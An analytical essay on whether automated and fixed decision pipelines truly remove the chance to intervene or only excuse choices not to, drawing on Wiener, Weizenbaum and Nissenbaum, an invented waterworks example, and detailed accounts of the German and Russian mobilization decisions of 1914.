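# Do Automated Decision Pipelines Remove the Chance to Stop, or Excuse the Choice Not To?

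## The dispute and five questions for judging it

A decision pipeline is a fixed sequence of steps, partly or wholly automated, that turns information into action. Examples include an air-defense network that assigns interceptors to radar returns and a program that trades shares based on market prices. Other pipelines consist mostly of people following a plan, with machines carrying the messages. Institutions build pipelines because a fixed sequence runs faster and more consistently than people deciding each case from scratch. But a fixed sequence is also hard to interrupt, and after a pipeline has done harm, the people who ran it often say nobody could have stopped it once it had started.

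Whether to believe them is an old dispute. The standard analogy is the summer of 1914, when railway timetables supposedly carried Europe into war, and a current example is the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. On one view, speed, coupling and delegation remove the chance to intervene. On the other, "the system left no choice" usually hides a choice that somebody could have made differently. The answer affects the remedy, because a process that runs too fast for anyone to stop needs different engineering, whereas one that people left running needs different orders, staffing or incentives.

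Both sides need a way to say when it is too late to stop. An off-ramp is a point at which people can still halt, delay or redirect a process with consequences they could bear. The point of no return is the step after which nobody can prevent or undo the effect. The stop window runs from the moment someone could first notice a problem to the point of no return. The last off-ramp normally comes some time before the point of no return, because deciding to halt, sending the order and carrying it out all take time.

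### The argument that people cannot keep up

Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, gave an early and still very strong version of the argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He accepted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build. But he worried that a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands what it was doing, by which time criticism is too late to prevent anything. He compared this to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react to what he sees.

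A stop switch is not enough, because a person also has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves are sound but who falls over because he gets no signal of where his limbs are. Operators are in the same position when a machine works through its data faster than they can follow, even if the switch works. Wiener considered the dangerous case to be action "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene" before it is over.

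Speed does more damage when the steps are tightly coupled, so that each triggers the next with no pause or slack. Halting one step then achieves little unless someone also stops whatever has already passed it, and a half-finished process can be more dangerous than a finished one.

Delegation takes away the understanding a person would need to object. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1972) described this happening in very large systems, including the programs that selected targets in Vietnam. Teams of programmers built such a system over many years, and most of them had left by the time anyone used it. By then nobody fully knew what rules it applied or could safely alter it much, because a substantial change to a program that no one understands is likely to break it.

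Even a person whose job is to check a machine's output may not really check it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and to miss errors it does not flag. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) treat it as a habit that forms over many decisions. They cite research in which people in high-stakes settings accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time, even when the recommendations were demonstrably wrong. That rate must depend heavily on the task and on how often the machine is right.

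Military engineers have cited speed as a reason to use computers since the first electronic machines. Forrester, Boyd and colleagues (1948), in *Forecast for Military Systems Using Electronic Digital Computers*, judged that only digital machines could process information fast enough for modern high-speed operations. The present-day argument adds a fear about crises between armed states. AI-enabled systems now work inside decision cycles where seconds matter, and Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, warns that without disciplined oversight they may accelerate a crisis and leave fewer opportunities to de-escalate.

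Not every example in this tradition depends on speed, though. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory running on a program for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier. The owner had enough time to notice the surplus, but his way of monitoring it failed, and he could have set up a different one.

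### The argument that somebody chose

Weizenbaum quoted Wiener's warning at length and agreed with it, but he also sharply criticized the excuse it can provide. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) discusses the period when computers entered American military planning. Jay Forrester, the lead author of the 1948 forecast, had told the US Navy in a memorandum that human organizations communicated too slowly for modern air warfare, whatever the merits of human judgment. Weizenbaum replied that the military had other options, an argument that the blog essay *Computer power conserves power* (2021) sets out with page references. The military could have given up some kinds of decision, or reorganized so that smaller units closer to events made them. The computer arrived in time to let the centralized structure stay as it was. "People are too slow" was true of one way of organizing people,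 but the fact that this organization was a choice was overlooked.

The reply is limited because smaller units would still have had to beat the bombers. Whether they could have done so depends on a matter of minutes, and a general argument about institutions cannot settle that.

Weizenbaum's larger complaint was about responsibility. In 1972 he had written that policy makers who rely on a system they do not understand keep the illusion of deciding while "responsibility has altogether evaporated." His father used to end arguments with "it is written," but a reader could at least picture the human author of a text, infer his values and disagree with him. The Pentagon's systems had, in effect, no authors, so nobody had grounds on which to challenge their output. Weizenbaum called the belief that technology dictates what happens next, and that individuals are powerless to intervene, a "self-fulfilling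 dream." People who believe it do not try to intervene, and their inaction then seems to confirm the belief.

Twenty years after the book, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum explained why such evasion comes so easily. Her essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) describes four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2022) restates them and extends them to machine learning. One barrier is the use of the computer as a scapegoat. Computers do tasks that people in responsible positions used to do, so when something goes wrong, the computer is the nearest cause. Once people have found one explanation for an injury, they tend to underestimate the part that other people played. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a causal part but has no intentions.

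The other barriers make it easier to use the computer as a scapegoat. So many people work on a large system that the visible cause of a mishap is often far removed from the decision behind it. Developers describe "bugs" as natural hazards for which nobody is responsible, and software companies disclaim liability in their terms of sale. According to Nissenbaum, people may fail to step forward because they are dodging blame or because they honestly cannot tell whose fault it was.

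Even some people who know computers well blame them for errors. Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male undergraduates majoring in computer science. They found that 83 percent attributed decision-making or intentions to computers, and 21 percent, about six students, consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. The sample was small, and the students were judging the computers of 1995.

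The bullet comparison also exposes a gap in the argument it supports. Whoever fired the gun is to blame, even though nobody could stop the bullet afterwards. Showing that someone is responsible for an outcome therefore doesn't show that anyone could have stopped it at the end, and the lack of a late chance to stop it doesn't excuse the people who started it. In much of the dispute, the two sides are talking about different moments.

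### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of automated weapons, and increasingly of other software, use three terms for a person's role in a pipeline. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before the system carries it out. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With humans out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can step in before the action takes effect.

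These arrangements differ in what happens when the human does nothing. An in-the-loop system waits if nobody answers its request for approval. An on-the-loop system carries on unless its supervisor intervenes, so the supervisor has to act before the stop window closes. However, the labels describe only the formal arrangement. An officer who must approve every action, but has ten seconds for each and no independent information, is formally in the loop but can check very little. Automation bias also weakens human checks, even when there is enough time.

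### Five questions

Neither slogan is exact enough to judge a particular case. The five questions below are a working tool for applying the same test to very different cases, and none of the writers above proposed them.

1. Which step can nobody undo, and when does it come?
2. Do noticing the problem, deciding, sending the order and halting together take less time than the stop window?
3. Had anyone prepared another course?
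4. Did anyone have both the knowledge that something was wrong and the authority to stop?
5. What did those people expect to lose by stopping?

Questions 1 and 2 test for technical lock-in, an inability to stop that comes from physics, speed or the design of the system, whatever the people in charge want. The comparison in question 2 is simple arithmetic. A stop succeeds only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to send the order + time to halt < stop window,

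where the clock for noticing starts at the first moment when someone could have noticed, which may be well before anyone did.

Questions 3 and 4 test for organizational choice, meaning a decision about plans, staffing, authority or pace that an institution could have made differently. An alternative has to exist in advance because people under pressure rarely improvise one, and stopping with no next step may look worse than carrying on. One person also has to have both the knowledge and the authority to act, or get them in time. Nissenbaum's problem of many hands describes how these are split between people, as when a technician who sees a fault is not allowed to act and the director who could act has not heard of it.

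Question 5 is about incentives. A commander who thinks pausing will lose the battle, or an operator who expects a reprimand for a false alarm, may see a chance to stop and not take it.

### The same twelve minutes, described twice

In an invented waterworks, software doses the water with chlorine and sends it toward a town. At 2:00 a sensor records a dangerous overdose. The water takes ten minutes to flow from the sensor past the last valve and into the town's pipes, where nobody can call it back, so the stop window is ten minutes. The operator takes two minutes to spot the reading. Company rules then require the duty manager's approval, and reaching the manager and getting a decision takes eight minutes. Relaying the order takes one more minute, and closing the valve takes another. The valve closes at 2:12, two minutes after the overdosed water has passed it.

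An engineer could call the failure technical because the water moved faster than the stopping procedure, while a critic could call it organizational because eight of the twelve minutes were spent getting a manager's approval. Both reasons would be accurate. If the rules had let the operator close the valve after one minute spent confirming the reading, the whole response would have taken four minutes: two to notice, one to confirm and one to close the valve.

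We can decide between the two descriptions by asking question 2 again and counting only the minutes that no change in rules, staffing or training could have removed. If the waterworks needed at least about four minutes and had ten, the water could have been stopped, and the company itself created the twelve-minute chain.

That second comparison separates three verdicts. People *could not stop* if even the quickest arrangement open to them would have taken longer than the stop window. If the pipe were shorter and the water arrived in three minutes, a four-minute response would be too late however well the company was run. People *had not prepared to stop* if they could have set up a quick enough arrangement but nobody had. This is the verdict on the waterworks as first described. It also applies where one person knew, another had the authority, and the institution had given them no way to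 reach each other in time.

They *chose not to stop* if someone with the knowledge, the authority and the time let the process run. Suppose the rules do allow the operator to close the valve, and by 2:03 she knows that the overdose is real. She leaves the valve open because a shutdown would bring the company a fine and her a reprimand. Choosing not to stop is not always wrong. If closing the valve would have cut off the water to a working fire crew, leaving it open might have been right, but it would still have been a decision made by someone who could give reasons for it.

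### Dating the choice

A technical limit may come from an earlier choice. Suppose the waterworks once had a tank that held treated water for half an hour, and the board removed it to save money eight years before the overdose, leaving only the three minutes that water spends in the pipe. The operator could not stop the water on the day of the overdose because the board had chosen a plant in which no operator could. An account of the overdose should date each choice, so that it separates what the operator could do that day from what the board decided eight years earlier.

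Weizenbaum argued in his 1976 book that a computer can become so entangled in a structure that nobody can remove it without wrecking the whole. Introducing it may then turn out to have been "an irreversible commitment," as he wrote in a passage that Nicholas Carr quotes in *Eliza's world*. That dependence is real, but particular managers created it when they could have chosen otherwise.

Checking dates guards against two mistakes of hindsight. One is retrospective fatalism, which means describing an outcome as unavoidable when alternatives were open at the time. The other is crediting people with options that only appeared later. What counts as unavoidable changes with the available tools. Cooper and colleagues point out that better debugging software can make a bug negligent that would once have been inevitable. The waterworks board should answer for what it knew, or could have found out,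 when it removed the tank, including whether anyone had worked out how long it takes to close a valve.

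## Germany on 1 August 1914 and the order to turn east

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb gunman in Sarajevo killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary. The Austrian government blamed Serbia, sent it an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on it five days later. Russia took Serbia's side and began to mobilize, calling up reservists, equipping units and moving them by rail to the positions set by its war plan. Germany was allied with Austria, and France with Russia. On 31 July the German government gave Russia twelve hours to stand down, but Russia did not. In each of these countries, between five and ten people decided whether to go to war, according to *Decisions for War, 1914–1917* (Hamilton and Herwig, 2004). One of them in Germany was Kaiser Wilhelm II. On the evening of 1 August he told his army to march east instead of west, and his chief general answered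 that it was too late.

### A timetable in numbered days

The German General Staff, the officers who planned campaigns, gave each day of mobilization a number instead of a date. The order Kaiser Wilhelm signed on 1 August, which appears in German History in Documents and Images' *The Kaiser’s Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*, set the dates by making 2 August the first mobilization day, so the fifth was 6 August and the twentieth was 21 August.

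The General Staff revised the plan for each year beginning on 1 April, and the plan depended on the railways. According to *Mobilization-3-Planning*, a web page on the German army of 1914, a military timetable replaced the civilian one for two weeks during mobilization. Planners scheduled 20,800 trains of 50 cars each to run over 20 days, timed to the minute, with one departing every 83 seconds on average. The trains were to carry 2.07 million men, 118,000 horses and 400,000 tons of supplies.

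Redirecting the deployment took more than switching the tracks. The trains ran slowly, so stations along the route had to have food and coffee ready. Medical officers inspected the farmhouses and wells the troops would use while they waited. If the staff moved an assembly area, they had to reroute its trains and sometimes build a new railhead. That would explain why small villages in the Eifel, the hills near the Belgian border, had such large rail yards and unloading ramps.

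Germany concentrated its preparations in the west because it expected to fight France and Russia together and lacked the troops to beat both at once. Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of the General Staff, set out a plan in a memorandum of December 1905, shortly before he retired. As Stein (2021) explains in *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*, the army would go through Belgium and the Netherlands, bypass the French border forts, destroy the French army about forty days after mobilization, and then turn east. France came first because it was near and might fall quickly, whereas a beaten Russian army could retreat into the interior and prolong the war. The General Staff never worked out the eastern half of the plan.

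Schlieffen's successor, Helmuth von Moltke, kept the sequence but changed the route. *The Schlieffen Plan* (Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross, 2014) reprints extracts from Moltke's deployment orders for 1913–14, which assigned seven armies with 23 active corps to the west and one army with three active corps to the east. A corps had roughly 40,000 men. In the same volume, the historian Annika Mombauer argues that the plan Germany used in 1914 should be named after Moltke, since he had spent years altering it.

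### From four o'clock to midnight

On 1 August the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, head of the civilian government, waited until four in the afternoon for a Russian reply. In Yellin's account, he then gave in to the war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, and arranged a meeting with Kaiser Wilhelm. The French government ordered its own mobilization at about the same hour. Wilhelm signed the German mobilization order at about five, and Moltke left the palace with it.

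A messenger called Moltke back before he reached his office. A telegram had arrived from Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, about a conversation with the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey. Lichnowsky thought Grey was offering to keep Britain neutral and guarantee French neutrality if Germany attacked only Russia. Lichnowsky had misunderstood him, as the blog Chicago Boyz (2018) notes, but nobody in Berlin knew that yet. Wilhelm saw a way to fight on one front and told Moltke to send the whole army east.

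Moltke refused. In the version quoted in *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984), he answered that "the deployment of millions cannot be improvised." An army sent east without preparation, he said, would arrive as a disorganized mob with no supply arrangements. He also warned that the French could then attack the Germans from behind, according to Historydraft's *Wrong Information*.

The two men reached a compromise, which Moltke described in memoirs that his widow published in 1922. The deployment would go west as planned, and once it was complete the railways could carry strong forces to the east. Moltke thus conceded that evening that the army could assemble on the French border without attacking and move elsewhere later.

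The 16th Infantry Division, based at Trier, was to occupy neutral Luxembourg as soon as mobilization began because the plan needed the country's railways, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. Without asking Moltke, Wilhelm had an aide order the division not to cross the frontier. Moltke was so upset that he later refused to sign the written confirmation of the order.

Wilhelm also telegraphed his cousin, King George V, that for "technical reasons" mobilization could not be countermanded, but that he would use his troops elsewhere if Britain guaranteed French neutrality. Yet in the same telegram he said he was stopping the attack, with orders sent to the troops on his frontier by telegraph and telephone. Weapons and Warfare quotes this message alongside one from the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, who asked his ambassador in Paris to keep the French quiet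 for the time being.

The halt order came too late for one unit, as Barbara Tuchman recounts in *The Guns of August* (1962), the popular history from which Van Evera takes Moltke's reply. At seven o'clock, on schedule, a company of the 69th Infantry Regiment crossed into Luxembourg and seized the railway station at Ulflingen, also called Troisvierges. Half an hour later a second party of Germans drove up and ordered the first to leave, saying there had been a mistake. By then the Luxembourg government had telegraphed the news to other capitals.

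George V's answer reached Berlin late in the evening. He wrote that there must have been some misunderstanding and that no British offer existed. Wilhelm summoned Moltke again at about eleven and, in Historydraft's version, told him, "Now you can do what you want." This ended a halt of about four hours. *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020) recounts that advance parties of the 29th and 69th regiments entered Luxembourg during the night by bicycle, car and train, and met no resistance.

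### Could the trains have gone east?

Moltke's refusal mixed a claim about railways with a claim about France. He had never expected France to stay out of a war between Germany and Russia. In a memorandum to Bethmann three days earlier, published in German History in Documents and Images' *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, he had treated a two-front war as inevitable. He may well have been right to fear a French attack, since France had started mobilizing before Lichnowsky's telegram reached the Kaiser. The Kaiser had the authority to overrule this judgment about risk, but he could not so easily overrule a claim about what trains could do.

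Moltke made the railway claim before the first day of mobilization had begun, which weakens it a little. Most reservists were still at home and most of the 20,800 trains had yet to load. Wilhelm was therefore asking for a different timetable by the next morning, rather than for Moltke to turn round an army already on the rails.

For years the General Staff had kept up a second plan, the Great Eastern Deployment, which would have sent the main force against Russia. Moltke stopped updating it in April 1913. His stated reason was that France would certainly join any war with Russia, so a plan that assumed French neutrality was a waste of effort. Georg von Waldersee, a senior staff officer who said he had helped to draw up the deployment plan, gave a further reason in September 1914, which Mombauer reports in a note. He said the planners hoped that having only one plan would prevent politicians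 from interfering at the last minute and spoiling the chance of the war they wanted in the west. This is one officer's recollection, written after the war had begun. If he was right, the General Staff deliberately removed the option of turning east sixteen months before Wilhelm tried to use it.

Some traces of the eastern plan survived. The list of papers for 1913–14 still includes a map titled "East II," marked as a study, but a map has far less detail than a railway timetable. The army had also grown quickly. *Mobilization-3-Planning* describes the huge amount of work the new formations of 1913 and 1914 created for staff officers. The last complete eastern timetable would have had no trains for those units.

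The orders for 1913–14 made no provision for a neutral France, although they show that the planners could write alternatives when they wanted them. If Russia stayed neutral, the Eighth Army was to leave the east and join the attack on France. One reserve corps was to guard the northern coast, but the staff had prepared trains to take it elsewhere if nobody threatened the coast. For the third mobilization day, they had also listed the stations where four Bavarian corps should unload if the staff relocated the deployment between Metz and the Vosges.

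The best-known rebuttal of Moltke is *Aufmarsch nach zwei Fronten* ("Deployment on Two Fronts") (Staabs, 1925), by Hermann von Staabs, a retired general who had once headed the General Staff's railway department. It uses 85 pages of text, tables and charts to argue that four armies could have moved from west to east. Tuchman gives the most precise version of his claim, that with notice on 1 August the railways could have put four of the seven western armies on the eastern front by 15 August, leaving three to hold off the French.

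The orders for 1913–14 give a rough idea of the size of that move. The western armies had between four and seven corps each, counting reserve corps, so any four of them came to between 17 and 22 corps. The plan placed only four corps in the east. Staabs's trains would have had to deliver another 17 to 22 in fourteen days, over routes and through stations that no current timetable covered. The planners were more cautious about a much smaller move west. If the deployment against Russia turned out to be unnecessary, they did not expect to withdraw any of the Eighth Army before the fifteenth mobilization day. Staabs assumed a change of direction before the trains had started, so the two moves differ, but the comparison makes his date look optimistic.

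He also had a reason to be optimistic. According to Tuchman, he took Moltke's "it cannot be done" as an insult to his old department and wrote the book to defend it. Wilhelm Groener, not he, was in charge of the railways in August 1914. He wrote when, as Ehlert and colleagues describe, Germany's former leaders were looking for someone to blame for losing the war. Historians can no longer fully check his tables, because an Allied air raid destroyed the army archive at Potsdam in 1945.

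Still, Moltke's word is not much better evidence, since he had his own plan to protect. Van Evera notes that many writers think German soldiers exaggerated how hard it would have been to turn east. Staabs's book makes it plausible that a railway staff with a few days' warning could have moved a large force in reasonable order, but it does not show that Moltke could have promised this on the evening of 1 August, with the first trains due to run the next day.

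### Why mobilization meant attack

Most armies could in principle mobilize and then wait, but the German army could not wait for long because Moltke had changed Schlieffen's route. Schlieffen wanted the right wing to pass through the southern Netherlands. Moltke wanted to keep the Netherlands neutral as a "windpipe," so that Germany could trade through Dutch ports if Britain blockaded its own. His decision forced some 600,000 men of the First and Second Armies into a corridor a few kilometres wide between Aachen and the Dutch border. The Belgian city of Liège lay directly ahead of them, and its ring of forts controlled the railways the advance depended on.

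Moltke thought the army could take Liège with its bridges and tunnels intact only if it surprised the Belgians before they had dug in between the forts. He therefore planned to attack with units of the standing army, long before the rest of the army had finished mobilizing. The following table lists the steps set by the orders for 1913–14, converted to 1914 dates. The row on Luxembourg is based on Weapons and Warfare.

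| Mobilization day | Date in 1914 | Planned step |
|---|---|---|
| On the order | 1 August | Troops enter Luxembourg |
| 1 | 2 August | Germany gives Belgium an ultimatum |
| Night of 4 to 5 | 5–6 August | Five brigades raid Liège |
| About 10 | About 11 August | Three divisions attack if the raid has failed |
| 12 | 13 August | First Army crosses Dutch territory if Liège still holds |

Every day of delay would have helped the defenders. General Leman, the governor of Liège, had about 25,000 regular troops, 4,500 garrison troops and 12,000 reservists and militia, according to *El labrador y la serpiente*. With another week, Belgian engineers could have properly demolished the bridges and railway tunnels near the border. They began on the night of 3 August, before any German soldier had entered the country, but their dynamite was old and had lost much of its strength, and they needed two attempts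 to bring down the main bridge at Visé, according to *August 3, 1914*.

As Van Evera puts it, Germany had no plan for mobilizing without attacking. Once the government ordered mobilization, it had in practice about four days before its troops attacked Liège, in neutral Belgium. The General Staff kept the raid so secret that hardly anyone in the government knew about it. On Van Evera's reading of the older histories, neither Bethmann nor Admiral Tirpitz, the navy secretary, had heard of it, and perhaps not even the Kaiser.

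The civilian leaders did know about the wider plan, though. In December 1912 Moltke had told Bethmann in writing that an offensive against France would have to violate Belgian neutrality. Stein finds that the political leaders explicitly approved the army's operational planning and so chose to submit to the soldiers. But they did not know how soon the army had to reach Belgium, so Bethmann could treat mobilization as leaving some time for diplomacy when the army's timetable left almost none.

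### Turning the army and halting it

On the evening of 1 August, Wilhelm wanted to send the army east and to keep it out of Luxembourg until he heard from London. He got the second within hours. The five questions give different results for the two aims.

Sending the army east required a new timetable. The staff normally spent months on each edition, and Moltke had one night before the first mobilization day. On question 2, an orderly change of direction on 2 August was almost certainly impossible. On question 3, the General Staff had kept a plan for deploying east until Moltke dropped it in April 1913. If he had kept it up to date, Wilhelm's order would have meant choosing one set of sealed instructions over another. The verdict is that Germany *had not prepared* to turn east. When Moltke said that evening that it could not be done, he was right largely because of his own earlier decision.

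Halting the advance required only a message. Lichnowsky's telegram arrived at about five o'clock, and the party at Ulflingen received its recall by about half past seven, so noticing, deciding, sending and stopping took about two and a half hours. The recall also answers question 1 for Luxembourg, because it showed that the army could still reverse that step. In Belgium, by contrast, German troops crossed the border on the morning of 4 August, and Britain declared war the same day. That crossing came more than sixty hours after the telegram, many times longer than a halt required.

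Wilhelm had the authority to stop and used it, but he lacked reliable knowledge. He was acting on a false report from London, may not have known about Liège, and depended on Moltke for any estimate of what the railways could do. Hamilton and Herwig count him and Tsar Nicholas II as two monarchs who said no to war during the crisis and then let their advisers change their minds.

The answer to question 5 explains most of the pressure to go on. Moltke had warned Bethmann on 29 July that Germany's military position was getting worse from day to day, and a halt of even a week could have kept him from taking Liège. But not all his colleagues thought a short delay would be fatal. Falkenhayn believed at one point that Germany could mobilize two or three days after Russia and Austria and still finish before them, although at other times he too pressed for speed. Even without Liège, the army could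 have advanced, because Moltke's orders provided for a march through Dutch territory on the twelfth day. Germany would then have lost its trade through a neutral Netherlands, a serious loss that the planners had already considered accepting.

Germany's leaders chose not to halt the advance. Wilhelm released it at eleven that night because the British offer had turned out not to exist, and no train schedule compelled him to do so then. A longer halt might not have saved the peace. Austria-Hungary had been shelling Belgrade since 29 July, Russia and France were calling up their armies, and nobody in Berlin had prepared a proposal to put to them while the troops waited at the border.

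## Russia's mobilization orders of July 1914

Two days before Moltke told Wilhelm that the German army could not turn east, Russian generals made a similar argument to Tsar Nicholas II. Nicholas wanted to mobilize only the troops who would face Austria-Hungary, and the generals said this would disrupt any larger mobilization that had to follow. On the evening of 29 July he overruled them, stopping an order for full mobilization just as a telegraph office was about to send it. He gave in the next day, and on 31 July he told Wilhelm that stopping the mobilization was technically impossible.

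### Partial and general mobilization

A partial mobilization would have called up reservists in the Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan military districts and readied thirteen corps for war with Austria-Hungary. A general mobilization covered the whole empire, including the districts on the German border. Sergei Sazonov, the foreign minister, at first favored the partial version because it would warn Austria not to invade Serbia, and he hoped Germany would tolerate it.

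The government had already begun preparing for either. At meetings on 24 and 25 July it approved a "period preparatory to war," and the army telegraphed the instructions between 4:00 p.m. on 25 July and 3:26 a.m. on 26 July, according to Van Evera. Officers came back from leave, units loaded ammunition and rations, and border posts went on alert, but no reservists left home. The French ambassador reported that the Warsaw, Vilna and St. Petersburg districts were secretly preparing too, so the measures extended beyond the Austrian front.

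In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a debate among historians and political scientists, Trachtenberg argues that the preparations would let Russia mobilize faster later, and that the government's attempt to hide them shows it knew they might provoke Germany. Reports of the preparations reached Berlin early on 26 July, and by the following afternoon German intelligence had concluded that Russia was preparing to mobilize.

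### The missing partial plan

Much of what we know about the Russian staff's reasoning comes from General Sergei Dobrorolski, who ran the army's mobilization section in 1914 and published his recollections in Belgrade after the war. Frantz summarized them for German readers in *Die russische Mobilmachung 1914*. Both men had a case to make. Dobrorolski denied that his superiors had deceived the Tsar, and Frantz, an official at the German state archive, blamed the Russian general mobilization for starting the world war.

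On 24 July Nikolai Yanushkevich, the chief of the General Staff, asked Dobrorolski to report on a partial mobilization. Dobrorolski warned him against it because the staff had no plan for one and would have to improvise an entirely new deployment against Austria-Hungary. The Warsaw district, which bordered both Germany and Austrian Galicia, would stay unmobilized, leaving the northern side of Galicia uncovered in a war with Austria.

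Frantz added two difficulties involving the Moscow and Kazan districts. Many of their units were supposed to assemble inside the Warsaw district, which a partial mobilization left out, and the two districts supplied most of the reservists for units elsewhere. A man living near Kazan might belong to a regiment in Poland. If the army called him up while his regiment stayed on a peacetime footing, he would have nowhere to go. If the staff put him in another unit, his own regiment would be short of men when it was mobilized later.

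The generals put this to the civilians in stronger terms. Vladimir Sukhomlinov, the war minister, warned Nicholas that after a partial call-up the army would need "much time" to restore the normal conditions required for a further one. Yanushkevich told Sazonov that once a partial mobilization had begun, a general one "could not be put into operation." In Van Evera's account, the civilians heard these warnings only after 28 July, when they had already announced a partial mobilization for the 29th. Dobrorolski, however, remembered Yanushkevich raising the objection at court earlier and persuading no one. Either way, Russia announced a partial mobilization four days after the officer responsible had pointed out that it had no plan for one.

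The main obstacle seems to have been the lack of a plan, not the railways. The difficulties Frantz describes concern which men belonged to which units and where those units were to assemble. The army was already changing this and expected every district to be able to mobilize by itself by the end of 1914, on much the same tracks as in July. Trains could accommodate a late decision if planners allowed for one. The Austro-Hungarian staff could stop or reroute its transports until the fifth day without losing much time, according to *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy. But in the last week of July, the Russian staff could not have reassigned the reservists of two districts and rewritten the timetables to match, so by then the missing plan did limit the officers on duty.

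It is less clear why nobody had prepared a plan for partial mobilization, given how many contingencies Russian planners considered. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, they allowed for Sweden, Romania, the Ottoman Empire, China and Japan as enemies, as well as Germany and Austria-Hungary, and provided for one army to guard the capital and the Baltic coast and another to cover the south. Van Evera suggests that they avoided a partial plan on purpose. Officers who expected Germany to join any war between Russia and Austria thought partial mobilization was dangerous, and a plan for it would have made civilians more likely to order it. Van Evera found little direct evidence of the officers' motives and inferred them from their other opinions. But the explanation resembles Waldersee's account of why Germany had only one plan, and it would give the generals a reason to exaggerate the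 difficulties.

### From two signed orders to one

On the evening of 28 July, after Austria-Hungary had declared war on Serbia, the staff drew up both orders for Nicholas to sign. He signed them the next morning, according to Mental Floss' *The Opening Shots of The Great War*. Yanushkevich then gave Dobrorolski the general order, which made 30 July the first day of mobilization. The order still needed the signatures of the war, navy and foreign ministers, and collecting them took Dobrorolski most of the day.

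That evening Nicholas received a telegram that Wilhelm had sent from Berlin at half past six. Wilhelm suggested that Russia could remain a spectator of the war between Austria and Serbia, and warned that Russian military measures would endanger his own role as mediator. According to *Cousins on the Brink* (Žukas, 2026), within twenty minutes Nicholas had withdrawn the general order and authorized mobilization against Austria alone. At about half past nine, Dobrorolski was at the telegraph office, ready to send the general order, when Yanushkevich telephoned and told him not to. The partial order went out around midnight.

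Dobrorolski returned to Yanushkevich's office and showed his dismay. Yanushkevich passed on a message from Nicholas, who said that the soldiers had done everything they could to get a general mobilization and that he took full responsibility for deciding against it.

The cancellation may not have stopped all mobilization. Earlier on 29 July, Yanushkevich had telegraphed Warsaw that 30 July would be the first day of general mobilization and that the formal order would follow. Frantz assumed that the other districts received the same notice. General Scheidemann mobilized his corps at Grodno on 30 July, and Frantz thought the general had probably acted too soon because of this notice.

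By 30 July Sazonov had given up hope of avoiding a general war. Yanushkevich argued to him that day that Wilhelm might persuade France to stay neutral and then attack Russia while it was in the middle of a partial mobilization. Alexander Krivoshein, the minister of agriculture, told Sazonov that delay meant marching toward "a certain catastrophe." Sazonov took the case to Nicholas that afternoon. Nicholas resisted for a time, saying he did not want to be responsible for sending thousands of men to their deaths, and then agreed.

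Yanushkevich reportedly wanted to disable his telephone once he had the order, so that nobody could cancel mobilization a second time. In one version of the call that followed, Sazonov told him he could now smash the telephone; in Dobrorolski's, Sazonov told him to give his orders and then disappear for the rest of the day. The general order went out a few minutes after six that evening, less than 21 hours after Nicholas had stopped the first one.

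Yanushkevich's remark about the telephone suggests that he thought the order could be cancelled again. If it had been unstoppable, he would not have needed to make himself hard to reach. The day's events also cast some doubt on his warning that a general mobilization could not follow a partial one, because one did. This is weak evidence, however, since the partial mobilization had run for only about eighteen hours, hardly long enough for reservists to reach the wrong places. A switch after several days might have gone far worse.

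### "Technically impossible"

In his telegram to Wilhelm of 31 July, reprinted in *The Willy-Nicky Telegrams*, Nicholas wrote that it was "technically impossible to stop our military preparations," which he said Austria's mobilization had made obligatory. He also gave his solemn word that his troops would take no "provocative action" while talks with Austria about Serbia continued.

The first statement is about calling men up and moving them, and the second is about what they would do once they arrived. A government that loses control of its railway timetable for a week can still keep its soldiers behind the border. Wilhelm made the same distinction the next day in his telegram to George V.

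The promise was believable, at least for a few days, because Russia's plan did not require its armies to cross a border in the first week. They could assemble on Russian soil and grow stronger as more reservists arrived. They could not have waited forever, since Russia had also promised France an offensive by about the fifteenth day of a war with Germany.

Nicholas's claim that stopping was "technically impossible" is harder to accept. He had stopped a general mobilization two days earlier, although that order had not yet reached anyone outside St. Petersburg. By 31 July reservists were reading the notices and leaving home, and reversing the order would have caused widespread confusion. But Uvarov, in *Dangers of a self-fulfilling prophecy*, reports that the generals called a reversal impractical and politically unfeasible, and that Sazonov argued that concessions would damage Russia's prestige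 and security. These are reasons for not wanting to stop, and Nicholas gave Wilhelm only the technical reason in his telegram.

### How Russia's step became Germany's deadline

The promise was of little use to Wilhelm's generals. Their plan to defeat France first relied on Germany mobilizing faster than Russia. If Russia started five days before Germany, the German army lost five days of that lead, even if no Russian soldier had crossed the border. Waiting therefore hurt Germany far more than Russia. The plan also called for a raid on Liège, so a German mobilization would quickly become an invasion.

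Russia's mobilization shows how plans can interlock even when nobody has coordinated them. Russia could still reverse its mobilization, but Germany took it to mean that time to respond was running out, and the planned German response included an attack that could not be undone.

An honest message could make matters worse. Early on 30 July, Nicholas told Wilhelm that Russia had decided on its current military measures five days earlier, purely for defense. According to Žukas's summary, the historian Sidney Fay thought the message angered Wilhelm, who believed he had been mediating in good faith while Russia gained a five-day start.

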